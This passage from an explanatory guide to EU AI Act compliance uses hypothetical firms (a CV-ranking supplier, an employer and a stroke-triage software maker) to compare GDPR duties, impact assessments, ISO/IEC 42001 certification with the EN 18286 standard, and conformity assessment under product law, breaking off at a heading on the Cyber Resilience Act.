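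B could cite its recruiters' freedom to open any CV, but this would be a weak defence if they hardly ever did so. The records and hidden-error tests described in the previous section would show how often they did. A stronger objection is that if *SCHUFA* covers every influential score, firms may have to treat ordinary decision aids as prohibited decisions. The Court's test limits this risk, since a score that recruiters often overrule after reading the CV does not determine the result.

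The contract exception will rarely help B. Official guidelines from 2018 accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need automated shortlisting, but a recruiter who spends three minutes on each CV can review 300 applications in 15 hours. Even where the exception applies, applicants must be able to obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

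Article 22 may also apply to earlier stages of recruitment. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), finalised in September 2026, say that a platform's choice of content for a user could be a "decision", notably if it can have serious consequences. If a job site never shows someone a suitable vacancy, that might count as such a decision.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

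When Article 22 covers a decision, Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that the controller must explain, in an intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but it may be sufficient to show how far different data would have changed the result.

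For the ranker, B could tell an applicant that two more years of payroll experience would have moved her from 34th place to 9th. An auditor can check ten such explanations by making the stated change to each CV and running the ranker again. If the applicant stays in 34th place, the explanation is false, even if it is clearly written.

A may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, the controller must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the two interests. National law cannot exclude access in all such cases. B's contract should therefore oblige A to supply what an authority might request.

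Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human plays a real part:

| | GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Based solely on automated processing, as *SCHUFA* interprets this | Based on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III, except critical infrastructure |
| Effect required | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
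| Who must answer | The controller | The deployer |
| What the person learns | The logic involved, and the importance and likely consequences of the processing | The AI system's role in the procedure, and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to contest | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | No |

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mostly covers decisions that Article 22 does not. Suppose a recruiter carefully reads two CVs with similar scores and rejects one. The rejected applicant probably cannot use Article 22, but she could ask B what part the score played and why she was rejected. B may need the recruiter's notes to answer, since the ranker's output cannot show the recruiter's reasons.

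The starting date for the Article 86 right is slightly unclear. The recitals give 2 August 2026 as the Act's general date of application, and Article 86 is not among the postponed sections. But the right depends on a system being high-risk under Article 6, which applies to Annex III systems only from 2 December 2027. Applicants probably cannot use the right before then, though B would lose little by answering such requests now.

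### Comparing the two impact assessments

B's DPIA under the GDPR and a city council's FRIA under the AI Act both examine the use of a system before it starts. They differ in almost every detail:

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Any controller, public or private | Public bodies and private firms providing public services, for Annex III systems other than critical infrastructure; also most users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
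| Trigger | Processing likely to create a high risk for people | Use of a high-risk system that the duty covers |
| Timing | Before processing starts | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 |
| Main contents | The processing and its purposes, its necessity and proportionality, the risks, and the measures against them | The process, the period and frequency of use, the people affected, the risks of harm, human oversight, and the response if harm occurs |
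| Consultation | The data protection officer, if there is one, and where appropriate the people affected or their representatives | Not required by Article 27, though a recital encourages it |
| Notification | Prior consultation with the data protection authority if a high risk would remain | Results go to the market surveillance authority |
| Updating | When the risk changes | When any of the contents change or become outdated |

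Private employer B needs a DPIA because it systematically evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result, which is one of the cases Article 35 lists. It doesn't need a FRIA, but a council using the same ranker needs both. According to Roccia in *A view from Brussels*, an EDPB legal officer said in June 2026 that whoever needs a FRIA most likely needs a DPIA, but that the reverse is not necessarily true.

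It is less clear when the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) applies to private firms that provide public services. A private hospital, for example, might use the ranker only to hire nurses, which is not itself a public service. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27* refers to the kind of organisation and does not say that it must use the system to deliver the service, so read literally, the duty covers the hospital. A court might read it more narrowly, but an auditor should expect a FRIA or a written reason for its absence.

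B can write much of its DPIA from A's instructions for use, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to use them for this purpose. If A is also B's processor, the GDPR requires A to help with the DPIA. B still has to supply the facts about its own recruitment, including whether it could manage without the ranker. A DPIA written entirely by the supplier probably lacks these facts.

If B's DPIA shows a high risk that B cannot reduce, B must consult the data protection authority before using the ranker. The authority has up to eight weeks to advise and can extend this by six weeks. A FRIA has no equivalent step. The council notifies the market surveillance authority of the results, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval.

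### Using parts of a DPIA in a FRIA

Under the original Article 27(4), a FRIA had to "complement" an existing DPIA. Some published copies, including Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, still carry that wording. The European Union replaced it in 2026, so a deployer whose DPIA already meets part of the FRIA duty may now refer to the relevant sections or copy them into the FRIA. The duty itself remains. For a council using the ranker, the overlap might look like this:

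| Required in the FRIA | Likely to be in the DPIA? | What the council may have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The process in which it uses the ranker | Mostly | How the ranking leads to an interview |
| Period and frequency of use | Partly | The number of vacancies and the planned end date |
| People and groups affected | Partly | Groups at particular risk, such as older applicants |
| Specific risks of harm | Partly | Harms beyond data protection, such as unequal access to public jobs |
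| Human oversight | Partly | Who carries out the measures in A's instructions |
| Response if harm occurs | Rarely in full | A complaints procedure, and who can suspend the ranker |

The main benefit of reusing evidence is that the council has to describe its recruitment process only once. The risk is that staff will copy a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) about data security and present it as an assessment of fundamental rights. Such a DPIA would also fall short of data protection law, which requires it to consider risks to people's rights and freedoms, including discrimination. An auditor should read the section on harms first, because it is the easiest to fill with text about passwords and encryption.

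The FRIA goes to the market surveillance authority, which may not have the DPIA it refers to. The council should attach the DPIA sections that the FRIA relies on and make sure that later edits to the DPIA do not change the FRIA unnoticed.

Under the amended Article 27(5), the AI Office must develop a template questionnaire, including through an automated tool, with room for these cross-references where relevant. Deployers must submit the completed template with their notification, but the AI Office does not appear to have published it by early December 2026. Until it does, a council could start from the six items in the table or from the model template outlined in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), which predates the amendment.

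### What each file leaves unproved

Even if A's technical documentation is complete, its tests are sound and its ranker treats women and men alike, A may have trained the ranker on CVs that people sent in for one vacancy, without telling the applicants or having a lawful basis. The test results would not reveal this, and a data protection authority could order A to delete the data or, in a serious case, the model. A's documentation also cannot show what B tells applicants, how long B keeps their scores or whether B's recruiters leave the decision to the ranker.

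B's data protection file could be equally good even if the ranker missed half of the suitable applicants. The GDPR requires fair processing, which gives an authority some grounds to object to a very unreliable ranker. But it does not require a test set, an accuracy threshold declared to customers or a quality management system. A DPIA that describes the risk of bias and lists "regular testing" as the remedy is not evidence that the testing has been done.

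An auditor can link the two files through facts that should be the same in A's documentation, B's DPIA and the notice to applicants: the ranker's version number, its purpose, the categories of data and the retention periods. If A's documentation states that the ranker does not use dates of birth but B's notice states that it does, one document is wrong.

### Guidance and amendments still to come

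The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR interact, but the guidelines have been delayed repeatedly. Late in 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor expected them early in 2026 (Andrews, *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*). In March 2026, Bertuzzi reported that a draft was expected in the coming months (*EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*). The two bodies do not appear to have published a draft by early December.

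In June, Roccia reported that the guidelines would include concrete examples and could allow operators to cover a DPIA and a FRIA in one document. That would go a little further than the amended Article 27, which provides for references and copied sections. An organisation that wants a single document now should keep the two sets of questions separate, so it can send each authority what that authority needs.

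The GDPR itself may change too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second reform, called simply the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the amendment to the AI Act. Fazlioglu listed it as still going through the legislative process on 28 October 2026. As the Commission proposed it, the reform would:

- allow automated decisions that are necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken them
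- confirm that legitimate interests can support developing and operating AI, subject to a balancing test and safeguards
- permit some sensitive data to remain in AI training sets and models if the developer has tried to avoid it and removing it would take disproportionate effort
- replace national lists of processing that needs a DPIA with EU-wide lists, and add a common template

The change to automated decisions would help B most, since B could no longer fail the contract test merely because its recruiters had time to read 300 CVs. B would still have to offer human intervention and show that the decision was necessary for a contract. Parliament and the Council can alter or drop any of these proposals, so an auditor should apply the GDPR as it stands.

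B should not wait for the outcome. On 11 November 2026, the EDPB chose automated decisions in recruitment for its 2027 coordinated enforcement. National authorities that join will look at candidate screening tools, the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access. Depending on where it recruits, B could have to explain its rankings to a data protection authority before the AI Act's high-risk rules apply to them.

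## What ISO/IEC 42001 certification proves and where the EU standard differs

Firm A holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and shows it to every employer that asks about its CV ranker. The certificate means that an outside body examined how the firm manages its AI work and found that it meets an international standard. The certifier did not have to test the ranker, and the certificate does not give the firm a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The EU now has its own standard for that purpose, EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers.

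### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same pattern as ISO's standards on quality and information security. A firm must meet all the requirements in these clauses to be certified.

| Clause | What A must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Identify its role, the parties with a stake in its AI, and the scope of the management system |
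| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
| 6. Planning | Assess and treat risks, assess the effects of its AI on people and society, and set objectives |
| 7. Support | Provide resources and competent staff, and keep documents under control |
| 8. Operation | Carry out these plans, and repeat the assessments at planned intervals and after significant changes |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and hold management reviews |
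| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and deal with their causes |

Annex A adds 38 controls, which are specific measures such as recording where data came from or planning how to tell users about incidents. They cover nine areas: policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessment, the system's life cycle, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers.

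Many controls let the firm decide how demanding its own requirements are. The control on data quality, for example, requires A to define quality requirements for its data and ensure that the data meet them. If A sets low requirements and meets them, a certifier has little basis for objecting.

A related standard, ISO/IEC 42005:2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects individuals, groups and society, including when to do so and what to record. It contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified against it. It could still help A find risks for its risk file and employer B find risks for its DPIA.

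### The scope and the statement of applicability

A firm decides which offices, activities and AI systems its management system covers. If the scope is "development of interview-scheduling software in Lyon", the firm's ranker is outside it, and the certificate is irrelevant to a customer who buys the ranker. The certifier checks that the scope is clear and fits what the firm does, but the firm does not have to include every product.

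Within that scope, A also has some choice over its controls. It assesses its risks, decides how to treat them, and compares its measures with Annex A to check for omissions. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. A firm that buys a finished model might reasonably exclude the control on preparing training data, but not once it starts to fine-tune the model on its customers' CVs.

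B should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability along with the certificate. Firms often treat the statement as confidential, but A could show it to B under a non-disclosure agreement. If A refused, B could not tell whether the certificate covers the ranker.

### How a certification audit works

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for management system certifiers, the process has five steps:

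1. **Stage 1:** The auditors read A's documents, check the scope, and confirm that A has planned its internal audits and management reviews and is ready for a full audit.
2. **Stage 2:** They interview staff and examine records to see whether A does what its documents describe. A major nonconformity, such as a required process that does not exist, blocks the certificate until A has corrected it and the certifier has verified this. For a minor one, an acceptable plan is enough.
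3. **Decision:** Someone at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decides whether to issue the certificate.
4. **Surveillance:** The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter audit.
5. **Recertification:** A needs a new full audit before the certificate expires after three years.

Auditors work from samples, so they can easily miss isolated failures. Suppose A released 12 versions of the ranker last year and skipped its own bias test on two of them. An auditor who picks three releases at random has about a 55% chance of missing both, since (10 × 9 × 8) / (12 × 11 × 10) ≈ 0.55. The auditor is much more likely to notice if A skips the test regularly.

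ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. Their auditors must know about AI as well as auditing, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit. This should prevent a firm that has only audited information security from offering AI audits without hiring anyone who understands AI.

A national accreditation body can check that a certifier meets these requirements by examining its procedures and watching its auditors at work. But accreditation is voluntary for ISO/IEC 42001, and a certificate from an unaccredited body can look much the same. B should look for the accreditation body's mark and check that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001. If A obtained its certificate before ISO/IEC 42006 came out in July 2025, B can also ask whether the certifier has since adopted the new requirements.

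### EN 18286 and its legal effect

EN 18286 comes from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* reports that the committee circulated a draft for comment and a first vote from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that it became applicable on 14 October, once the Official Journal had published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

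The standard provided no presumption of conformity in the three months between its adoption and its citation in the Official Journal, because only the citation creates that presumption. Adam Leon Smith, in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, calls this one of the most widely misunderstood points in EU product law. On 23 July, before the citation, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) already described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". Even now, "with the EU AI Act" is too broad, because the presumption covers only the provisions that the standard addresses.

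Those provisions are reportedly Article 17(1) and part of Article 11(1), which covers technical documentation. The citation can also carry restrictions, so an auditor should read both the annex to the decision and Annex ZA of the standard, which maps the standard's clauses to the Act. If A follows EN 18286 in full, the presumption covers A's quality management system but not the accuracy or fairness of the ranker.

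A does not need certification against EN 18286, because it uses internal control and the presumption of conformity depends only on whether A follows the standard. An outside audit could provide good evidence that it does, but would not change A's legal position.

### Why the Commission did not accept ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but decided that it was unsuitable. Adopting the existing international standard would have been quicker, and European standards organisations often do this. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission cited "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

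ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under ISO/IEC 42001, A could enter "losing our largest customer" and "marking down mothers" in the same register and set its own criteria for accepting both. The Act requires A to manage only the second, and A cannot accept that risk just because fixing it would cost too much.

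The two standards also differ in purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly. According to the introduction to the draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), quality means compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers.

The freedom to leave out controls is a further obstacle. Adam Leon Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not let a provider make arbitrary decisions, such as selecting from a list of controls. The European Commission's criteria for reviewing draft standards include the same principle. If providers could choose which parts to follow, authorities would have to presume conformity without knowing what a provider had done.

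Despite these differences, ISO/IEC 42001 requires firms to assess effects on individuals and society, so a conscientious firm may already have most of what the Act demands. But a less conscientious firm can do much less and still obtain the certificate, which is a good reason not to attach a legal presumption of conformity to it.

### Article 17 compared with both standards

The ISO/IEC 42001 ratings in this table assume that A has excluded no controls. The clause numbers for EN 18286 come from the October 2025 draft and may differ in the final text.

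| Element of Article 17(1) | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Strategy for compliance, including conformity assessment and modifications | Missing | Covered (4.4, 9.3) |
| (b), (c) Design control, verification and quality of development | Partly covered, since A sets its own objectives | Covered (8.3, 8.4) |
| (d) Tests before, during and after development, and their frequency | Partly covered, without the frequency | Covered (8.4) |
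| (e) Technical specifications, and other solutions where standards fall short | Missing | Covered (guidance in Annex B) |
| (f) Data management | Partly covered, with little on retention | Covered (8.5) |
| (g) Risk management under Article 9 | Partly covered, with a different concept of risk | Partly covered (8.1), with details left to another standard |
| (h) Monitoring after release | Partly covered, without the plan the Act requires | Covered (9.4) |
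| (i) Reporting serious incidents | Partly covered, with a plan for telling users but no deadlines for telling authorities | Covered (9.5) |
| (j) Communication with authorities, notified bodies and customers | Partly covered, with nothing specific to notified bodies | Covered (7.3) |
| (k) Record-keeping | Partly covered, without the Act's ten-year period | Covered (4.5) |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | Partly covered, without security of supply | Covered (7.1, 9.2) |
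| (m) Responsibilities of management and staff | Covered | Covered (5.3) |

An auditor who knows a particular firm might rate some elements differently. The two "missing" ratings are the most certain, because both elements concern the Act itself, which ISO/IEC 42001 was not designed to implement.

### What firm A can reuse and what it must add

The draft of EN 18286 does not require a separate management system, and it includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001. A can therefore keep its assignment of roles, staff training records, document control, internal audits, management reviews and supplier checks, with small changes. Its test procedures and data records will probably need more work.

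A should first ensure that its quality management system covers the ranker, regardless of the certificate's scope. It should then review the exclusions in its statement of applicability. If A excluded the control on event logs because its customers run the software on their own servers, it would have to drop that exclusion, because Article 12 of the Act requires the ranker to be capable of recording events wherever it runs.

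The risk criteria also need rewriting. If A combines financial loss, damage to its reputation and harm to applicants in one score, that score can hide serious harm to a few people. A should judge harm to health, safety and fundamental rights separately, so that a profitable contract cannot offset it.

Several documents will probably be new:

- a compliance strategy that sets out the ranker's classification, its assessment route and who decides whether a change is a substantial modification
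- a list showing which standard or other solution A uses for each requirement in Articles 8 to 15
- a monitoring plan for the period after release
- a procedure for reporting serious incidents to authorities, with deadlines and a deputy for every role
- a retention schedule that keeps the required documentation for ten years

An auditor can test the result with a single event. For example, if a customer complains that the ranker has rejected every applicant over 60, A should be able to show who received the complaint, who decided whether it was a serious incident, which risk entry changed and whether the next release contained a correction. A firm with a good ISO/IEC 42001 system may do well on most of this test but fall short on notifying an authority.

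### The standards still in preparation

EN 18286 describes how a provider should organise its work. Other standards are meant to set out what the work must achieve. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards service, listed these projects in July, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard:

| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Project |
|---|---|---|
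| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality and governance of data sets | 10 | prEN 18284 |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1, ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281 for computer vision, ISO/IEC 23282 for language |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 |

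None of the European titles on the list mentions robustness, although the Commission requested specifications for it. The computer vision project is of little use for A because the ranker processes text.

All of these were still in development in October, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. The bias draft, which opened for public comment that month, has the clearest timetable. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal 349 days after its comment period began. At the same pace, the bias standard would be cited between mid-September and mid-October 2027, about two months before the rules for recruitment systems apply. A draft that opens for comment after 18 December 2026 would, at that pace, be cited after those rules apply.

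The committee may be able to work faster. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the first vote was positive. Comments from the consultation would then have to wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The organisations call this measure exceptional and temporary. It could save months, but a provider might build its processes around a first version with known faults that the committee was already correcting.

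Speed also depends on whether the drafts are good enough to cite. According to the European Commission, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, scope and fit with one another. Reviewing standards at the draft stage should reduce the risk that the Commission rejects the finished versions.

Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications if the standards organisations refuse its request for standards, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that do not meet the request or do too little for fundamental rights. The Commission can also act only if no suitable standard has been cited and none is likely to be within a reasonable time. Following common specifications gives the same presumption of conformity as following a cited standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is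 at least equivalent, so they are harder to ignore than a standard.

The missed deadlines appear to meet one of these conditions already. In February 2026, however, the Commission was not planning common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance would help A interpret the Act but would not give A a presumption of conformity. A will therefore still need the record of its own solutions, which it can compare with each standard once that standard is published.

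### Whether a certificate helps or misleads a buyer

The case for certification is strongest where the law provides no outside check, as with A's ranker. An accredited certifier visits A every year, talks to the people who build the software and can suspend the certificate. This may be the only independent examination of a supplier that a small employer without AI specialists can get. Certification also requires A to audit itself regularly, which can uncover problems long before a customer would.

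The objection is that buyers overestimate what the certificate proves. An employer that sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" next to a ranker may reasonably think someone has tested the ranker. Under the rules for certifiers, A may not put the certification mark on its product or use it in a way that suggests the product conforms, but A may still announce on its website that the company is certified. Many readers will not notice the difference. The AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* explains that certification applies to the management system, so the certificate does not prove that individual employees are competent either.

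Certifiers also depend on fees from the firms they audit, and some sell training and standards. The breast implant manufacturer PIP had an approved quality system throughout its fraud. Accreditation makes such failures less likely, but the accreditation body checks only a sample of the certifier's work, and the certifier checks only a sample of A's.

Both sides can agree that a certificate is useful for choosing which suppliers to examine further, but it misleads a buyer who checks nothing else. B could give A some credit for an accredited certificate whose scope names the ranker, then ask for the test results by group, the latest audit report and the list of unresolved nonconformities. If A produces these quickly, certification has probably been useful.

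### Who writes the standards

Once the Official Journal cites a standard, authorities must give it legal weight, so it matters who wrote it. Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the experts' affiliations and meeting minutes made public, and it wanted consultants to disclose their clients.

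The European Commission replied that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts in a survey launched in March 2025. It also argued that industry should have a central role, because technical standards need technical knowledge and companies are their main users. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group responsible for quality and risk management. The consumer body ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

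These facts weaken the claim that large companies wrote EN 18286 for themselves, but they do not show who had the most influence. A company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may send a volunteer to a few. The Commission acknowledges in its reply that such groups struggle with the length and cost of the process, although the EU funds some of them. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, including AI. The "independents" could also include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainants wanted to find out whether they did.

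Outsiders cannot settle the question because the committee's rules protect participants' identities and affiliations. The Commission said that it held no official statistics and could see only which national body had appointed each expert. The location of meetings was also disputed. In answers to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) confirmed that a meeting in Dublin had taken place in a Microsoft office and added that a university had hosted the next one, in Bath.

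In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice held that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards that have become part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for cited standards, so anyone should now be able to request EN 18286 from it instead of buying a copy. But the Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the same public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

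The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration but still asked the Commission for more transparency. Confidential discussion can help experts compromise, and publishing every early draft might confuse firms that are trying to comply, but neither reason justifies hiding who pays the experts. Publishing the names of their employers and main clients would reveal no technical secrets and would let the public check the Commission's claim that the committee is balanced.

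## When other EU law already requires an assessment

Makers of toys, lifts and medical devices have carried out conformity assessments under EU product law for decades, but no such law required anyone to assess recruitment software like firm A's before the AI Act. Article 43(3) of the AI Act keeps the existing procedures for these manufacturers and adds the AI requirements, so they go through one assessment instead of two.

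### One procedure for the product and its AI

Article 43(3) of the AI Act, which the European Union rewrote in 2026, covers high-risk AI in products under Annex I, Section A. The manufacturer must follow the assessment procedure in the product law. That assessment must now also cover Articles 8 to 15 of the Act and the quality management system under Article 17. If a notified body takes part, it has the same powers over data, tests and models as under Annex VII.

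The change to this part of the article, which the recitals call a "technical correction", could mean real work for some firms. A toy maker, for example, can have a notified body examine a specimen of a toy without showing it a quality management system. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the body will have to assess the maker's quality management system and keep it under surveillance.

High-risk AI does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. What matters is the product law:

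| Product law | What the manufacturer must do about the AI |
|---|---|
| Always requires a notified body, as for higher-risk medical devices | Have the body assess the product and its AI together |
| Allows self-assessment if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards for the whole product, as for toys | Self-assess only if it also follows harmonised standards or common specifications for everything in Articles 8 to 15 |
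| Never requires a notified body | Nothing under this route, because the AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1), though Annex III may still apply |

No toy maker can currently meet the condition in the second row, because most of the standards for Articles 8 to 15 do not exist yet. If they are still missing on 2 August 2028, a firm that normally assesses its own toys will need a notified body because of the AI inside them. The same paragraph of the Act states that this should not happen unless the product law requires it. A manufacturer could rely on that sentence in a dispute, but an auditor should apply the condition on standards because it is more specific.

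Existing notified bodies can assess the AI requirements before they are designated under the AI Act, provided the authority that notified them has checked their independence and their competence in AI. They must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. It is less clear whether a body that applies on time can continue assessing while it waits for a decision. According to the recitals, its power to do so lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the rules for products begin. The article sets only a deadline for applying, which suggests that the body could continue. A manufacturer should ask its notified body when it plans to apply and what it will do if the decision is late.

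### Software that flags suspected strokes

Suppose firm D sells software that reads head scans from emergency departments, flags suspected strokes and moves those scans to the top of the radiologist's list.

The Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Under its Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. MDCG 2019-11, the official guidance on medical software, gives image analysis for treatment decisions in acute stroke as an example of class III. D might argue for class IIb if its software only reorders the list and a radiologist still reads every scan.

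That argument affects how closely the notified body examines the device, but not its status under the AI Act. All three of the higher classes require a notified body, so the software is high-risk under Article 6(1) in any of them. High-risk status under the AI Act does not raise the device's class. MDCG 2025-6, the joint guidance from the EU's medical device coordination group and the AI Board, explains this. The guidance dates from June 2025, so D should check the dates it gives and its account of Article 43 against the amended Act.

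D's software may also be on the Annex III list, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients. The Portuguese technology institute IPN pointed out in *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* (2026), a summary of Parliament's draft amendments, that Annex III may include some medical devices. Under Article 43(3), the device procedure takes precedence, but the article does not settle the starting date. The rules for Annex III start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for products, and the final text has no special date for a system that belongs to both groups. D should plan for the earlier date. A public hospital that uses the software would also need a FRIA if the software is on the list, but not if it is high-risk only as a medical device.

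### What the AI Act adds to the device file

D can keep one set of technical documentation for both laws and sign one declaration of conformity. Much of the content already exists, because device law is demanding:

| Part of the file | Already there under device law | What D adds for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Harm to patients and users, weighed against the clinical benefit | Harm to fundamental rights, such as poorer detection in one ethnic group |
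| Performance | A clinical evaluation | Accuracy metrics in the instructions, and thresholds set before testing |
| Data | Evidence that the clinical data are sound | The origin, labelling and representativeness of the training data, and an examination for bias |
| Use | Usability tests and instructions | Oversight measures, including ones against automation bias |
| Records | Identification of each version | Automatic logs |
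| Security | Protection against unauthorised access | Defences against poisoned training data and manipulated scans |
| Incidents | Reports of serious incidents to device authorities | Reports under the AI Act only for breaches of fundamental rights law |

Under the two laws, an auditor asks different questions about the same results. Suppose a hospital takes 2,000 emergency head scans, of which 100 show a stroke, and the software flags 90 of the strokes and 190 other scans. It finds 90% of the strokes, but only 32% of its 280 flags are correct. The clinical evaluation has to show that patients benefit, and they may well benefit if 90 people are treated sooner.

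The AI Act also requires D to look at who the ten missed patients were. Suppose ten of the strokes occurred in people under 50 and the software missed five of them. It would have found 50% of strokes in younger patients and 94% in everyone else. Ten cases are too few to estimate the rate for younger patients precisely (the 95% interval runs from 24% to 76%), so D would need more scans from this group before it could state how well the software works for them.

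Oversight also needs a closer look, because the software moves 280 scans to the front of the queue and a patient whose stroke it missed may wait longer than they would have without it. Warning radiologists that they remain responsible does not shorten that wait. D could build in a maximum waiting time for unflagged scans, and the auditor could test it on a busy night.

### Removing duplicated duties

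A manufacturer can already fit the AI Act's tests, risk management and quality procedures into its existing ones, as long as it meets every requirement. The Commission must publish guidelines on how to do this by 1 August 2027.

Article 2(13), added in 2026, allows the Commission to limit duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 for AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1). It may do so only if the product law in Section A protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the duty in question, and if the limit does not lower the Act's overall level of protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts that name the systems, the duties and the conditions.

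For D, the best candidates are probably document retention, corrective action and parts of the quality management system, where device law has long had detailed rules. The examination for bias is a much weaker candidate, because device law has no close equivalent.

A manufacturer cannot make this decision for itself. Until a delegated act covers the product, an auditor should ask for evidence for each requirement that the manufacturer says device law already covers. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such an act and can extend that period by three more. An act adopted on the last permitted day might therefore not take effect until February 2028.

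### Machinery

The 2026 amendment treated machinery differently, moving the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I. This regulation covers products such as industrial robots and saws with cameras that detect hands. Almost none of the AI Act applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of a product in Section B. Articles 8 to 15, the AI Act's conformity assessment and the deployer's duties do not apply.

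The Commission must instead write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after release and serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. That will be true only if the Commission finishes in time, because the AI Act has no provision to fill the gap. Parliament and the Council have at least two months to object, so the Commission has to adopt the acts by early June 2028, and manufacturers will need them much sooner to design their machines.

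In the meantime, from 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires a notified body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Once the AI requirements are added to that regulation, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show compliance until machinery law has its own standards.

An auditor in a factory should still check for uses listed in Annex III. Machinery law governs a robot's camera that stops the arm when a hand comes too close. But if the same camera also scores how fast each worker packs boxes, the scoring is a listed employment use, and the AI Act applies to it in full.

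Aviation has been in Section B from the start, and the Commission has a looser duty there than it does for machinery. When it makes certain aviation rules, it must take the AI requirements "into account", whereas for machinery it must ensure that the new rules reflect them.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

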